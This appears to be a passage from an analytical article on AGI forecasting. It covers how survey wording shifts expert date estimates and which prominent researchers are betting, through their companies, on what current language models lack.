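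Surveys about dates are even more sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, takes its main figure from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same researchers gave 2116 when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey just a year before.

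The review points out that respondents to such surveys may be unusually optimistic about their field, and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by asking its expert panel about AI's effects on society instead. The median expert expects AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, which could happen under any of the four readings.

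Expert opinion is mostly a summary of the other evidence, so it should not carry the same weight as a separate argument. It adds most where the experts know something that outsiders don't. The staff of the leading laboratories are best placed to have such knowledge, but they also have the most money at stake.

### Who is betting on which reading

Several well-known researchers have committed their work, and other people's money, to a view about what today's systems lack.

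| Researcher | What he thinks is missing | Reading | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Networks that predict an abstract summary of the world and plan with it | Extension | AMI Labs |
| Ilya Sutskever | The ability to generalise as well as people do | Extension | Safe Superintelligence |
| Richard Sutton | Learning throughout life from the results of one's own actions | Extension | Keen Technologies |
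| Demis Hassabis | Continual learning, memory and better reasoning | Extension | Google DeepMind |
| Gary Marcus | Explicit manipulation of symbols | Component | Robust.AI, which he co-founded with Brooks |

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that general methods that use a great deal of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Advocates of larger LLMs like to quote it, and people often take Sutton for a supporter of the scale reading, but he thinks LLMs themselves rely on human knowledge because they learn from what people wrote and not from the consequences of their own actions. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from the change between one prediction of reward and the next. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system uses much the same rule, as reported in Transformer. This match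 gives some support to Sutton's hope that what he thinks is missing will also be a learning rule.

Sutskever helped start the current era by co-creating AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks a second age of research has begun. In late 2025 he said that models generalise far worse than people and that a system that could learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. By then investors had valued his company at $32 billion, although it had no product. LeCun's company raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

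Marcus is more moderate than his reputation suggests. In 2018 he wrote that some parts of a general intelligence would probably manipulate symbols and others would not, and that deep learning would still handle much of perception.

Investment is evidence of what investors believe, and founders have an incentive to say that the market leaders lack something. Altman has the opposite incentive when he says that scaling will keep working. The ventures may still be useful as experiments. If AMI Labs builds a system that learns a new physical task from a few attempts, and LLM developers with far more computing power can't match it, LeCun will have shown that the scale reading leaves something out. He will have been wrong about what is essential if the LLM developers do it first by enlarging their present systems. The comparison may soon become harder to interpret, because some of the largest laboratories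 are also building world models. Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for very large models that simulate the world.
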